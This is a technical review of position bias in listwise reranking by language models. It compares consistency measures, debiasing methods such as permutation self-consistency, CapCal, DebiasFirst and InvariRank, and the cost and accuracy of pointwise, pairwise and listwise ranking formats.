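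Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, found a similar separation in real models. They tested Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on recommending films from MovieLens-32M and books from Amazon Books. A first-stage recommender supplied lists of 15, 25 or 50 items, and each model ranked every list in 20 shuffled orders. Bito and colleagues read the rankings from the probabilities of the identifiers, so the same prompt always gave the same ranking and no output was malformed.

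They measured consistency at three levels:

- Pairwise preference instability divides the prompt into regions, such as start, middle and end. For each pair of candidates, it takes the share of runs in which one beats the other, for every combination of regions, and subtracts the lowest share from the highest. The result is averaged over all pairs.
- Global preference inconsistency finds the single ranking that best fits all the runs, then measures the share of pairwise preferences that contradict it. Bito and colleagues used an approximate search, since checking every ranking would take too long.
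- Listwise output consistency is the average tau between complete rankings.

Three regions give nine combinations, so 20 shuffles provide only about two observations of each for the pairwise measure, and a single unusual run can make the gap between the highest and lowest values very large. The global measure doesn't isolate cycles. It would be 0.14 in the first worked example, which has no cycles, because seven of the ten pairs contradict the best ranking in one run out of five.

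These are the results for Llama on MovieLens with 25 items. HR@5 is the share of lists with at least one relevant item in the top five. The last three rows show existing methods for reducing position bias: bootstrapping combines three shuffled calls, STELLA corrects for the model's usual bias, and SGS picks one item at a time and reshuffles the rest.

| Method | HR@5 | nDCG@5 | Pairwise instability | Global inconsistency | Average tau |
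|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary call | 0.556 | 0.230 | 0.478 | 0.115 | 0.636 |
| Bootstrapping | 0.548 | 0.226 | 0.299 | 0.083 | 0.748 |
| STELLA | 0.592 | 0.232 | 0.833 | 0.365 | 0.118 |
| SGS | 0.563 | 0.232 | 0.197 | 0.059 | 0.827 |

For an ordinary call, average tau ranged from 0.58 to 0.70 across the six combinations of model and dataset, so the rankings from two shuffles differed on roughly 15 to 21% of pairs. The four methods ranked in the same order on all three consistency measures every time. This agreement is weaker confirmation than three independent measures would provide, because the global measure and average tau can both be calculated from the same table of pairwise preferences. Bito and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are not independent.

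High accuracy and even average exposure did not guarantee consistent rankings. STELLA had the highest HR@5 in all six combinations, but its average tau stayed below 0.13. In the tests with Llama on MovieLens, it also gave items a similar chance of reaching the top five wherever they appeared in the input, whereas an ordinary call favoured items that appeared later. SGS was the most consistent method and also had fairly even exposure, so consistency and even exposure can improve together.

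STELLA's accuracy may not mean much, however. When Bito and colleagues tested the method on similar lists of 25 in *One Pass, Any Order*, agreement between its top fives was only 0.21 to 0.25. If this is the share of items in common, random choice would give 0.20. Neither paper reports a random ranking for comparison, so the ordinary calls may have been little better than chance, in which case a nearly random method could compete with them. The methods also do their own shuffling, which may add noise that the test doesn't separate from the effect of input order.

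### Moving one relevant passage

With relevance judgments, researchers can test the effect of order more directly by moving a passage known to be relevant through the list. In *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) took the top 20 passages for each query in a web-search test set and put the relevant one in each position from 1 to 20 in turn. They compared three existing rankers (RankZephyr, FIRST and ListT5) with their own, DebiasFirst, trained to be less sensitive to order.

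The three existing rankers, RankZephyr, FIRST and ListT5, did worse when the relevant passage came late in the list, while DebiasFirst's nDCG@10 stayed nearly level. But DebiasFirst scored lower than RankZephyr when the passage was in the first three places, and lower than FIRST and ListT5 when it was in the first four. Favouring early passages can therefore raise the score when a search engine nearly always puts the best passage near the top.

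This test shows at which input positions a ranker loses relevant passages, which tau can't show. But it tracks only one passage, not how the others move. If the others stay in search order, a passage placed at the end also comes after all its strongest competitors, so shuffling them too would better isolate the effect of position.

Comparing accuracy before and after shuffling the input can miss instability in the rankings. *InsertRank* (2025) reports that shuffling lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's average score from 0.334 to 0.285 on BRIGHT, a search benchmark that requires reasoning, but changed it from 0.480 to 0.488 on R2MED, a medical one. The R2MED result shows only that the shuffled rankings were about as good on average, and they could still have differed from one another.

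### Consistent but wrong

A language model can rank passages consistently without judging their relevance, just as a program that sorts them alphabetically does. Frohmann and colleagues saw this in training. Their method penalises a model when a candidate's score changes between two shuffles of the input, and a separate term keeps the scores tied to relevance. Without that term, the model's scores became consistent but no longer reflected relevance.

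Even among useful rankers, the most consistent may not be the most accurate. In *One Pass, Any Order*, Bito and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B to rank films in the usual way and also built a version designed to ignore input order. The order-ignoring version was more consistent, with an average tau of 0.988 compared with 0.886 for the ordinary one, but less accurate, with an nDCG@10 of 0.817 compared with 0.849.

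### Proposed causes

One explanation is that a model reads from left to right. *ResRank* blames this for a loss of more than six points on BEIR when its ranker received BM25's list in reverse, but reports no test of the explanation. The version that Bito and colleagues designed to ignore order provides better evidence. Preventing candidates from using one another's text raised average tau from the ordinary version's 0.886 to 0.919. Giving every candidate the same position numbers as well raised it to 0.988. (In exact arithmetic it should have reached 1, so the remainder is probably computational noise.)

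Bito and colleagues conclude that interaction between candidates is the main source of order sensitivity. Their figures make this less clear, since adding the shared position numbers produced the larger gain. Shared numbers without blocking interaction between candidates gave only 0.539, so both changes are needed. Because the experiment blocked all interaction, it can't show whether one-way reading causes the sensitivity. Testing that would require a model in which candidates can use one another's text in both directions.

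Qiao and colleagues also suggest that, because of how models are designed, attention weakens with distance from the query and the earliest words in a prompt receive too much of it. They took both effects from research on language models in general and did not isolate either one in a ranker.

Another possible cause is a preference for certain identifiers, whatever the passages contain. Lv and colleagues measured this preference by replacing every passage with the same placeholder or a blank. An unbiased model should then choose each identifier with equal probability, but the models they tested did not. Subtracting the preference from the real rankings improved Qwen3-0.6B on all ten benchmarks, which suggests the preference affects real rankings. Qwen 2.5 7B improved on eight and got worse on two.

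The preference may be for a position rather than an identifier, because [1] always labels the first passage. Lv and colleagues' correction still helped when they replaced the numbers with letters, but this doesn't settle the question because A was then always first. Assigning identifiers at random would separate the two effects. Identifiers can't fully explain the changes in ranking, because the models Du tested still changed their rankings when the items were reordered but each kept its own letter.

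Models trained to rank may also learn to favour early places when their training lists are in search order, because doing so lowers the training error. Qiao and colleagues tested this by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on lists in different orders. The table gives average nDCG@10 over ten datasets.

| Order of the training lists | Tested in search order | Tested in shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
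| Search order | 50.2 | 40.3 |
| Random shuffles | 51.6 | 49.8 |
| Each passage rotated through many places | 51.9 | 51.9 |

Shuffling the test lists lowered the first version's score by almost ten points but did not lower the last version's. This is the strongest evidence for any of the proposed causes, although the first version probably also trained on fewer lists, since shuffling the training lists creates extra copies. The evidence applies only to models trained to rank. The general-purpose models that Bito and colleagues tested had no such training, and their rankings still changed with the input order.

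## Making the ranking depend less on input order

If shuffling the candidates changes the ranking, a developer can respond in several ways. The easiest is to rank several shuffled copies of the list and combine the results, which works with any model that returns text. If the interface also returns probabilities, a program can estimate the model's bias toward certain positions in the prompt and subtract it. A developer who controls the model can use training to remove the bias, or change how the model processes the list so that input order barely affects the scores.

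### Combining rankings of shuffled lists

Tang and colleagues call their version of the first approach permutation self-consistency. The program repeatedly shuffles the candidates and has the model rank them, 20 times in their experiments. It then chooses the ordering with the lowest total distance from all the results, known as the Kemeny ranking. The distance between two orderings is the number of pairs of candidates they put in opposite order.

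Suppose three shuffles produce the rankings ABC, BAC and ACB. Three candidates have six possible orderings.

| Ordering | Distance to ABC | Distance to BAC | Distance to ACB | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| BAC | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| ACB | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| BCA | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| CAB | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| CBA | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

ABC wins with a total of 2. It also matches the majority on every pair, since two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and all three put A above C. The second and third rankings each reversed a different pair, so the other two rankings outvoted each reversal.

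The method does not produce a single best ranking if the input rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Each of the three rankings has a total distance of 4, and the other three possible orderings have a total distance of 5. If the program breaks the three-way tie using the initial order, the result again depends on input order. A fixed rule, such as sorting by passage ID, avoids this but is unrelated to relevance. Ranking the passages in more shuffled orders may break the tie.

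The Borda count is a simpler way to combine rankings. It adds up each candidate's places and sorts by the total, lowest first. It can't resolve the cycle either, because all three candidates total 6. It sometimes disagrees with the Kemeny ranking. If three rankings are ABC and two are BCA, A's places add up to 9 and B's to 8, so the Borda count puts B first. The Kemeny ranking is ABC, because three of the five rankings put A above B. In Tang and colleagues' tests, the Kemeny ranking scored only about 0.4 points higher than the Borda count on average. Finding the Kemeny ranking can take very long in theory, but at the sizes they used it took less than 0.05 seconds of processor time.

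### What repeated shuffling gained

Tang and colleagues first tested the method on tasks with a known correct order, such as sorting ten arithmetic expressions by value. On that task, combining the rankings raised Kendall's tau (multiplied by 100) from 83.5 to 89.6 for GPT-4, from 64.0 to 75.2 for GPT-3.5 and from 34.7 to 52.9 for Mistral 7B. All seven models improved on all three sorting tasks. The combined rankings also scored higher than the ranking from the best of the 20 input orders.

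The gains on passages were smaller. The table gives nDCG@10 for the two TREC editions, with passages retrieved by BM25. The first number in each pair is for an ordinary ranking and the second is for the combined one.

| Model and list | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 20 passages in one call | 60.95 / 61.49 | 57.64 / 59.62 |
| GPT-4, 20 passages in one call | 60.88 / 64.88 | 57.78 / 62.49 |
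| GPT-3.5, 100 passages in windows | 68.00 / 70.77 | 62.08 / 62.70 |
| GPT-4, 100 passages in windows | 75.00 / 75.66 | 70.36 / 71.00 |
| RankVicuna, 100 passages in windows | 66.83 / 68.70 | 65.49 / 65.68 |

With 20 passages from SPLADE++, a stronger first-stage method, GPT-4 gained 3.7 points on the 2019 queries and 6.6 on the 2020 ones. The 2020 gain may overstate the method's benefit. GPT-4's ordinary ranking scored 71.97 on those queries, exactly the same as SPLADE++ alone, so GPT-4 may have left the list almost unchanged. RankVicuna lost about half a point on each set of queries when it started from SPLADE++. Its developers had already trained it on shuffled lists, which left less bias to remove.

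These models are now old, and the accuracy results in a 2026 comparison by Bito and colleagues are less encouraging. One method they tested, bootstrapping, uses the Borda count to combine rankings from three shuffled input orders. It raised average tau from 0.58–0.70 to 0.72–0.80, but changed nDCG@5 by only −0.005 to +0.013.

Most of the benefit comes from the first few shuffles. In Tang and colleagues' tests, five shuffles gave 67% of the gain from 20, and the improvement slowed sharply after five to ten. The calls can run in parallel, and 20 of them took at most 25% longer than one. But the developer pays for every call, so 20 shuffles cost about 20 times as much as one.

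Raising the sampling temperature, a setting that makes the model's output more random, also produces different rankings to combine, but the candidates are in the same order in every run. If the model favours whatever comes first, the same candidate benefits each time, and combining the runs preserves its advantage. Tang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 0.75 and found little effect overall, but a large loss on a sentence-ordering task. They suggest that ranking doesn't benefit from exploring different lines of reasoning the way solving a maths problem does. Because their runs also used shuffled lists, the test shows that a higher temperature adds little to shuffling, but it doesn't directly compare the two.

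Du tested whether developers could save money by shuffling only the lists that seem unstable. Du compared two rankings of each list, then combined four new ones. The more the first two disagreed, the further combining tended to move the ranking, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.43. But the disagreement didn't reliably show whether the move would bring the prominence of popular and less popular items closer to their share of the relevant items. On average, combining the rankings did this on MovieLens but had the opposite effect on KuaiRec, another recommendation dataset, with both models. When Du shuffled only the most unstable 10, 25 or 50% of lists, in seven of the 12 tests another policy gave a better overall result without making more calls.

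### What shuffling can't remove

Combining rankings cancels a bias only if shuffling spreads it evenly over the candidates. Many shuffles will evenly spread an advantage for the first place in the prompt, because every candidate is equally likely to be first. Five shuffles may still spread it unevenly. For example, a given candidate has about a 3% chance of landing in the second half of the list all five times.

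Shuffling the passages does not remove a model's preference for long or confidently worded ones, and more shuffling can make the resulting mistakes more consistent. Suppose a model ranks a long passage above a more relevant short one in 60% of orders. A majority vote over five shuffles is wrong 68% of the time, and a vote over 21 shuffles is wrong 83% of the time.

Tang and colleagues' proof that the combined ranking approaches the correct one depends on excluding such cases. It assumes that every pair is more likely to come out in the right order than the wrong one. If the chance of error is at most 1/2 − δ for each pair, and the runs are independent, the chance that the majority gets any pair wrong among n candidates after m runs is at most

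n² exp(−2mδ²).

This falls towards zero as m grows, but only if δ is positive. The guarantee doesn't apply when a model favours the wrong passage in most orders.

The method also has trouble with lists that need several calls. Tang and colleagues shuffled the passages inside each sliding window but moved the window up the original list, so the result still depended on the initial order. They measured this dependence by reversing BM25's list. The scores below are nDCG@10 after combining 20 rankings.

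| Model and list | TREC 2019, BM25 / reversed | TREC 2020, BM25 / reversed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 20 passages in one call | 61.49 / 62.88 | 59.62 / 59.59 |
| GPT-4, 20 passages in one call | 64.88 / 65.60 | 62.49 / 62.27 |
| GPT-3.5, 100 passages in windows | 70.77 / 57.32 | 62.70 / 55.73 |
| GPT-4, 100 passages in windows | 75.66 / 69.63 | 71.00 / 65.89 |

With one call, the starting order made almost no difference, as expected after shuffling. With windows, reversing the list lowered scores by 5 to 13 points. The program also needed 20 calls for each of the nine windows, or 180 per query. Gross criticises the method for needing all the candidates in one prompt. SiftRank avoids this by using random batches.

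Shuffling can also make a weak model's rankings worse by discarding a useful initial order. Lv and colleagues combined ten rankings that Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, produced from shuffled inputs. On four of ten benchmarks, the combined ranking scored lower than a single ranking that started from the search order. This risk doesn't apply to sampled answers, which have no useful initial order.

### Subtracting the preference for a place

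Lv and colleagues designed CapCal to remove the bias without repeated rankings. It replaces the passages with placeholders, keeping the query and identifiers unchanged, and measures the model's preference among them. It then subtracts that preference from the probabilities for the real passages.

In this invented example, the model is choosing the first of three passages.

| | [1] | [2] | [3] |
|---|---|---|---|
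| Probability with the real passages | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Probability with placeholders | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Difference from an even one-third | +0.27 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| Corrected score | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

Without the correction, [1] would come first. But the model favours [1] even when the passages are placeholders, and after the correction [2] wins. The formula for each candidate d is

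S(d) = P(d | real passages) − α × (P(d | placeholders) − 1/n),

where n is the number of candidates still to be placed. The strength of the correction, α, is a constant β multiplied by the entropy of the real probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. With β set to 0.5, α is 0.53 in the example. If the real probabilities were 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, α would be only 0.20, and [1] would stay far ahead. Lv and colleagues chose this design because they expect a model to rely on position mainly when it is unsure which passage is best.

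After choosing a candidate, the program repeats the calculation for the next place, using constrained decoding to keep the ordering valid. For an identifier that takes several tokens, such as 12, it multiplies the token probabilities. According to Lv and colleagues, the method adds one pass through the model. The placeholder prompt contains the query, so the program has to run that prompt again for each new query.

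CapCal raised Qwen3-0.6B's average nDCG@10 from 49.85 to 54.93 on five web-search benchmarks and from 29.69 to 35.60 on five specialised ones. Qwen 2.5 7B gained only 0.2 points on the first set and 2.1 on the second. Lv and colleagues claim gains of more than ten points for the small model, but in their main results it gained that much only on ArguAna, a dataset about arguments, where its score rose from 10.97 to 24.48.

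CapCal scored higher than combining ten shuffled rankings on nine of the ten benchmarks with Qwen3-0.6B and on six with the larger Qwen3-8B. Its advantage with the smaller model is partly because shuffling hurt that model's results. CapCal also takes much less computation, so it is preferable even with the larger model when probabilities are available.

CapCal assumes that the model's preference for a position stays the same whatever the passages contain. Lv and colleagues' test of different placeholders gives reason to doubt this. Besides their standard placeholder, a short fixed sentence, they tried blank space, random text and a copy of the first passage, at various lengths. On the 2019 queries, all eight versions scored higher than the uncorrected 49.16, ranging from 50.24 to 58.38. On the 2023 queries, six of the eight scored lower than the uncorrected 54.57. The measured preference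 therefore depends on the placeholder, and a developer would need to test a placeholder before relying on it.

Short placeholders may also miss some kinds of position bias. If a model overlooks passages in the middle of a long prompt, a prompt with 20 short sentences may not reproduce the problem. Matching the length of each passage with blank space improved all five web-search scores, but it beat the standard placeholder on only two.

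CapCal's tests measure accuracy, but a correction that is right on average can still leave the rankings unstable, as STELLA's were in Bito and colleagues' comparison. STELLA also needs a lot of computation. It first learns how often each input place leads to each output place, which takes 18,750 trial rankings for 150 test lists of 25 items with one relevant item each. It then makes up to ten calls per list.

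### Training on varied positions

Qiao and colleagues built DebiasFirst by changing the data and the penalty used to train FIRST, a ranker that sorts candidates by the logits of their identifiers.

To make the training data, the researchers shuffle each list, divide it into groups and rotate the groups. If the shuffled list is A B C D E F and there are three groups, the model trains on A B C D E F, C D E F A B and E F A B C D. Each candidate appears once near the start, once in the middle and once near the end. Random shuffles would spread the candidates this evenly only on average.

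The new penalty gives more weight to moves that the ranker rarely makes. Qiao and colleagues first measured how often FIRST moved a passage from each input place to each output place. They took 20 passages for each of 3,000 queries, shuffled them ten times and had FIRST rank all 30,000 lists. Without position bias, each of the 400 possible moves would account for 0.25% of the total. For each pair of candidates i and j, DebiasFirst divides FIRST's penalty by ω_i × ω_j, where ω is the measured share of moves from a candidate's input place to its correct rank. Suppose moves from first to first make up 0.5% of the total and moves from twentieth to first make up 0.125%. All else equal, a passage that belongs first then counts four times as much in training when it starts twentieth as when it starts first.

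Training DebiasFirst took seven hours on four Nvidia A100 processors, using 40,000 lists ranked by GPT-4. The training requires access to the model's weights, but once trained, DebiasFirst needs no more calls than FIRST.

When passages arrived in search order, average nDCG@10 over ten datasets was 52.4 for DebiasFirst and 51.6 for FIRST. When Qiao and colleagues shuffled the passages, the scores fell to 52.0 and 49.8, drops of 0.4 and 1.8 points. With rotation but not the new weights, DebiasFirst scored 51.9 in both tests. With the new weights but not rotation, it scored 52.5 in search order and 51.9 after shuffling. Using both made little difference to the averages, but it gave the steadiest scores when Qiao and colleagues moved the relevant passage through the list.

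DebiasFirst's training raised scores more than repeated shuffling did. Qiao and colleagues ranked the TREC queries in 20 shuffled orders with each model, then combined each model's rankings using permutation self-consistency. All 20 individual DebiasFirst runs beat FIRST's combined ranking on the 2019 queries, and 17 did on the 2020 queries. Combining the DebiasFirst runs still raised its scores slightly, which suggests that some dependence on order remained. DebiasFirst reached its best score after four shuffles on the 2019 queries and six on the 2020 queries, compared with six and eight for FIRST.

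On Climate-FEVER, a dataset for checking claims about the climate, however, DebiasFirst scored lower than FIRST with all four first-stage methods. All the tests used windows of 20 passages, so it's unclear whether the training would work for lists of 100 in one call. The training may also be less effective on very small models. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on shuffled lists, and CapCal still raised its score on the 2019 queries from 61.15 to 65.53. But they used random shuffles, without Qiao and colleagues' rotation or weights.

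### Separating the candidates inside the model

InvariRank, the order-ignoring version that Bito and colleagues compared with ordinary training, uses an attention mask to limit what text the model can use when it processes each candidate. The model can use the instructions, the user's history and that candidate's own text, but nothing from the other candidates. InvariRank also gives every candidate the same starting position. If the instructions and history take up 300 tokens, and two candidates have 40 and 25 tokens, an ordinary model numbers the candidates' tokens 301–340 and 341–365, while InvariRank numbers them 301–340 and 301–325. Swapping the candidates therefore doesn't change the text the model can use for each one or the candidate's distance from the user's history.

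The score is the average log-probability of the candidate's tokens, given the instructions and history. InvariRank scores all the candidates in one pass and sorts them. During training, it compares candidates in pairs and penalises each pair in the wrong order by

|ΔnDCG| × log(1 + exp(−σ(s_i − s_j))),

where s is a candidate's score, i is the more relevant candidate, σ is a scaling constant, and ΔnDCG is how much nDCG would change if the two swapped places. Bito and colleagues trained each model for 500 steps of 16 lists. A developer has to control the attention mask and the position numbers as well as the weights, so the method won't work through an ordinary commercial interface.

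InvariRank's scores are pointwise by the definition used here, although Bito and colleagues call it listwise. Apart from rounding errors, a candidate would get the same score if it were the only one in the prompt. The list matters during training, when the penalty compares scores. In use, the main advantage of scoring candidates in one prompt rather than in separate calls is that the model processes the user's history only once.

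One reason for putting candidates in the same prompt was to let the model compare them directly, and InvariRank prevents that. Bito and colleagues acknowledge that this may discard useful information. They also trained the same models with the same penalty but without the mask or shared positions, so comparing the two versions can test whether it does. The table gives the ordinary version's result first and InvariRank's second.

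| Model and dataset | nDCG@10 | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, films | 0.849 / 0.817 | 0.886 / 0.988 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, books | 0.411 / 0.387 | 0.776 / 0.983 |
| Mistral 7B, films | 0.870 / 0.852 | 0.877 / 0.994 |
| Mistral 7B, books | 0.462 / 0.417 | 0.741 / 0.985 |

InvariRank was less accurate than the ordinary version every time, by 2 to 10%. The difference can't come from a helpful input order, because Bito and colleagues averaged the scores over several shuffles. A further test with Llama on films suggests that the mask caused the loss. The ordinary version scored 0.768 on nDCG@5, the mask alone lowered this to 0.730, and adding shared positions lowered it only slightly more, to 0.726.

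The objection is therefore partly right, but the loss is modest. Even with the mask, training helped far more than the lost interaction hurt. Without training, Llama's nDCG@10 on films was only 0.238. The results also don't show what the ordinary version learned from the other candidates. It may have compared them with one another or picked up patterns in how Bito and colleagues assembled the lists, which included sampled items as filler.

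The drawback could be different in passage search, where several candidates may answer the same question and small differences matter. LongRanker's results don't settle whether it is, since limited interaction helped and unrestricted interaction hurt.

A model can also let candidates interact without making their order matter. *Set-Encoder* (2024) describes a ranker that does this by having passages exchange information through special tokens. The ranker is a cross-encoder, a model that reads a query together with a passage and returns a score. When trained to rank passages by both relevance and novelty, it outperformed a pointwise version of the same model. Interaction should help with novelty, because whether a passage adds anything new depends on what the others contain.

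## Listwise against pairwise and pointwise ranking of fixed candidates

A developer could also avoid most order sensitivity by using pointwise scoring or by comparing each pair in both orders. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much compute each format uses and how well it ranks the same fixed candidates.

### Calls and tokens

Suppose there are n candidates of c tokens each, and the instructions and query add p tokens to every prompt.

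- Pointwise scoring takes n calls of p + c tokens.
- Comparing every pair once takes n(n − 1)/2 calls of p + 2c tokens. Asking in both orders doubles this to n(n − 1) calls.
- Listwise ranking takes one call of p + nc tokens if the list fits. With a sliding window, it takes (n − w)/s + 1 calls of p + wc tokens.

The table shows the cost of ranking 20 candidates of 200 tokens, with 100 tokens for the instructions and query.

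| Format | Calls | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 20 | 6,000 |
| Pairwise, one order | 190 | 95,000 |
| Pairwise, both orders | 380 | 190,000 |
| Listwise, one call | 1 | 4,100 |
| Listwise, windows of 10 moving 5 places | 3 | 6,300 |

Pairwise comparison in both orders uses so many tokens because the model reads each candidate 38 times. The gap widens with longer lists because the number of pairs grows with the square of the list's length. With 100 candidates, pairwise comparison in both orders takes almost five million tokens.

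Listwise ranking can use more tokens than pointwise scoring. For 100 candidates, RankGPT's overlapping windows use 36,900 tokens, while pointwise scoring uses 30,000. Listwise ranking saves the most tokens when the candidates share a long prompt. If a judge needs a 3,000-token conversation to assess 20 answers, pointwise scoring sends the conversation 20 times and uses 64,000 tokens, while one listwise call uses about 7,000. Some providers charge less for repeated text at the start of a prompt, which narrows the difference in price.

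Running time depends more on output length. A pointwise or pairwise call can stop after one token, and all the calls can run at once. A listwise call has to generate about 80 tokens, one after another, to order 20 candidates.

### What each format does best

A single listwise call is a good choice when the model is strong, the list fits comfortably in the prompt, and the developer needs only the order. It takes little compute, and the model can apply one standard to all the candidates.

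Pointwise scoring works best when the list keeps changing. If a 21st candidate arrives, the program makes one new call and compares the score with the 20 it has stored. Pairwise comparison needs 40 new calls, and a listwise ranker has to read the whole list again. With pointwise scoring, a program can also set a minimum score and reject every candidate if none reaches it. This works only if the scores are calibrated across calls.

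Pairwise comparison is the easiest of the three methods for the model. Qin and colleagues argue that ordinary training doesn't prepare a model to write a full ordering or give calibrated scores, but that the model can usually tell which of two passages is better. They tried the RankGPT prompt on Flan-UL2, an open model with 20 billion parameters, and could use very few of its answers. The model often named a single passage or listed the identifiers in numerical order. When they asked about pairs, only about 0.02% of answers had the wrong format.

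Asking about each pair of passages in both orders also exposes position bias, because a model that always picks the first passage will pick a different one when the order is reversed. A single listwise call doesn't include this check.

### Early tests on search passages

The first comparisons tested only two of the three formats on the same model. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* compares a listwise prompt with the two earlier pointwise methods, query probability and the relevance question, on text-davinci-003. These are the nDCG@10 scores for ranking BM25's top 100 passages.

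| Method | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Listwise | 61.50 | 57.05 |
| Pointwise, relevance question | 50.58 | 56.87 |
| Pointwise, query probability | 45.37 | 45.93 |
| BM25 alone | 50.58 | 47.96 |

The listwise prompt clearly beat query probability, but its lead over the relevance question is less certain. On the 2019 queries, the relevance question scored the same as BM25 at cut-offs of 1, 5 and 10, so that run may have returned BM25's order unchanged. On the 2020 queries, the relevance question did change the order, and it scored almost as well as the listwise prompt. Ma and colleagues' test on GPT-3 is better evidence for listwise ranking, which led by between one and six points.

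Qin and colleagues compared pairwise and pointwise ranking on Flan-UL2, again with BM25's top 100. They tried comparing every pair, and also a method that needs fewer comparisons, a sliding window of two passages that moves up one place at a time. If every judgment is correct, ten passes put the top ten in order. The BEIR column is an average over seven datasets.

| Method | Calls per query | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 | BEIR |
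|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, relevance question | 100 | 64.61 | 65.39 | 45.24 |
| Pairwise, every pair | 9,900 | 72.42 | 70.68 | 52.78 |
| Pairwise, ten passes | Up to 1,980 | 72.65 | 70.46 | 53.55 |

Pairwise comparison was much more accurate, but it used at least ten times as many calls. Qin and colleagues also report a single pass on the 2019 queries, which takes 198 calls, closer to the number pointwise scoring needs. That pass found a better first passage than pointwise scoring, with an nDCG@1 of 78.29 against 70.93, but ranked the top ten worse, with an nDCG@10 of only 57.58, seven points below the pointwise score.

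The ten-pass method's small lead on BEIR comes from Touché, a dataset about arguments, where BM25's order beats every ranker in the test. Without Touché, comparing every pair averages 56.6 and ten passes average 56.2. Ten passes probably did better on Touché because they kept more of BM25's order.

That dependence on BM25 hurts the ten-pass method when the initial order is bad. Reversing the list on the 2019 queries lowered its score by almost eight points, to 64.84. Among the pairwise methods, only comparing every pair, which needs many more comparisons, avoided the loss, with its score staying at 72.40. Qin and colleagues call the ten-pass method quite robust, and it did lose far less than gpt-3.5-turbo's listwise ranking, whose score halved in the same test, but its loss is still substantial.

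Because Flan-UL2 couldn't produce usable listwise rankings, Qin and colleagues had to compare their pairwise results with listwise rankings from other models. GPT-4 scored 75.59 and 70.56 on the two TREC editions. The much smaller Flan-UL2 came close to it on the first and matched it on the second, a strong result for an open model in 2023. The comparison doesn't show how well GPT-4 would have done with pairwise ranking.

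### A larger survey with newer queries

In *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?*, Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues (2025) tested 22 pointwise, pairwise and listwise ranking methods on BM25's top 100 passages. They added 148 new queries, with documents collected after April 2025, to reduce the chance that a model had seen the answers in training.

The best listwise and pointwise results on the new queries were almost equal. RankZephyr, a listwise ranker with 7 billion parameters, reached an nDCG@10 of 62.65, and RankLLaMA, a pointwise ranker with 13 billion, reached 61.94. The two models also differ in size, base model and training, so the 0.7-point gap is not evidence that either format is better.

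Abdallah and colleagues conclude that seeing documents together makes rankers more robust to new material. They report average drops of 8% for listwise methods, 12% for pointwise and 15% for pairwise. But the scores of individual methods don't show this pattern when compared with their scores on the 2019 TREC queries.

| Method | Format | TREC 2019 | New queries | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankZephyr | Listwise | 74.22 | 62.65 | 16% |
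| monoT5, 3 billion parameters | Pointwise | 71.83 | 60.75 | 15% |
| EcoRank with Flan-T5-XL | Pairwise | 59.62 | 54.97 | 8% |
| BM25 | None | 50.58 | 46.42 | 8% |

BM25 has no training data to memorize, so its drop suggests that the new queries are harder. EcoRank is also the only pairwise method that Abdallah and colleagues ran on these queries, and it isn't purely pairwise, because it first filters the passages with pointwise calls. They didn't run Qin and colleagues' method.

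Some of the other scores look like the result of faults in the setup. ListT5, a listwise ranker that did well on the older benchmarks, scored 9.72 on the new queries, far below BM25. Abdallah and colleagues suggest a mismatch with its training data, but a mismatch alone should not make the ranking so much worse than the order it started from. On another dataset, the pointwise ranker InRanker put a correct passage first for exactly 15.90% of questions at all three of its sizes, compared with 23.46% for BM25. An average that includes results like these can't show which format generalises better.

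The survey's speed results are more useful. On the new queries, a small version of monoT5 took 130 seconds, while a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with the RankGPT prompt took more than 53 minutes. The small monoT5 was also better at placing a relevant passage near the top. A pointwise ranker trained for search can therefore be faster and more accurate than a small general-purpose model that writes out orderings.

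### Judging stored answers

Wang and colleagues tested listwise, pairwise and pointwise ranking on the same models, using 1,313 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with four stored answers. Their 13 small models did worse than chance, partly because a tie or a malformed answer counts as wrong, while a random guess always names one answer. Counting ties as wrong lowers pointwise scores because two good answers can easily get the same rating on a scale from 1 to 10.

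Six larger models did better. The table shows how often each picked the best answer, as a percentage. (In the published table, the row of averages has the Gemma and Qwen results the wrong way round. The figures here follow the results for the individual subjects.)

| Model | Pointwise | Listwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 7.4 | 24.8 | 24.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 13.8 | 30.5 | 32.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 20.1 | 39.5 | 38.8 |
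| Gemma 3 27B | 27.8 | 45.6 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 36.8 | 18.3 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 34.4 | 21.8 | 30.9 |
| Average | 23.4 | 30.1 | 33.9 |

Pairwise judging has the highest average across all six models, but only because of the two Qwen models. For the other four, listwise and pairwise judging both average 35.1%, although pairwise needs at least six calls and listwise needs one. For the Qwen models, pointwise scoring is the best format and listwise is the worst.

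The two Qwen models' listwise results vary too much between subjects to reflect judgment alone. The models picked the best answer 53.3% and 56.2% of the time on general questions, but only 4.2% and 7.3% of the time on maths. The maths results are far below chance, so most of those answers must have been ties or malformed. A likely cause is the limit of 512 output tokens per call, since a model that first works through four maths solutions could run out of tokens before it gives the ranking. Pointwise scoring allows 512 tokens for each answer, or 2,048 in all.

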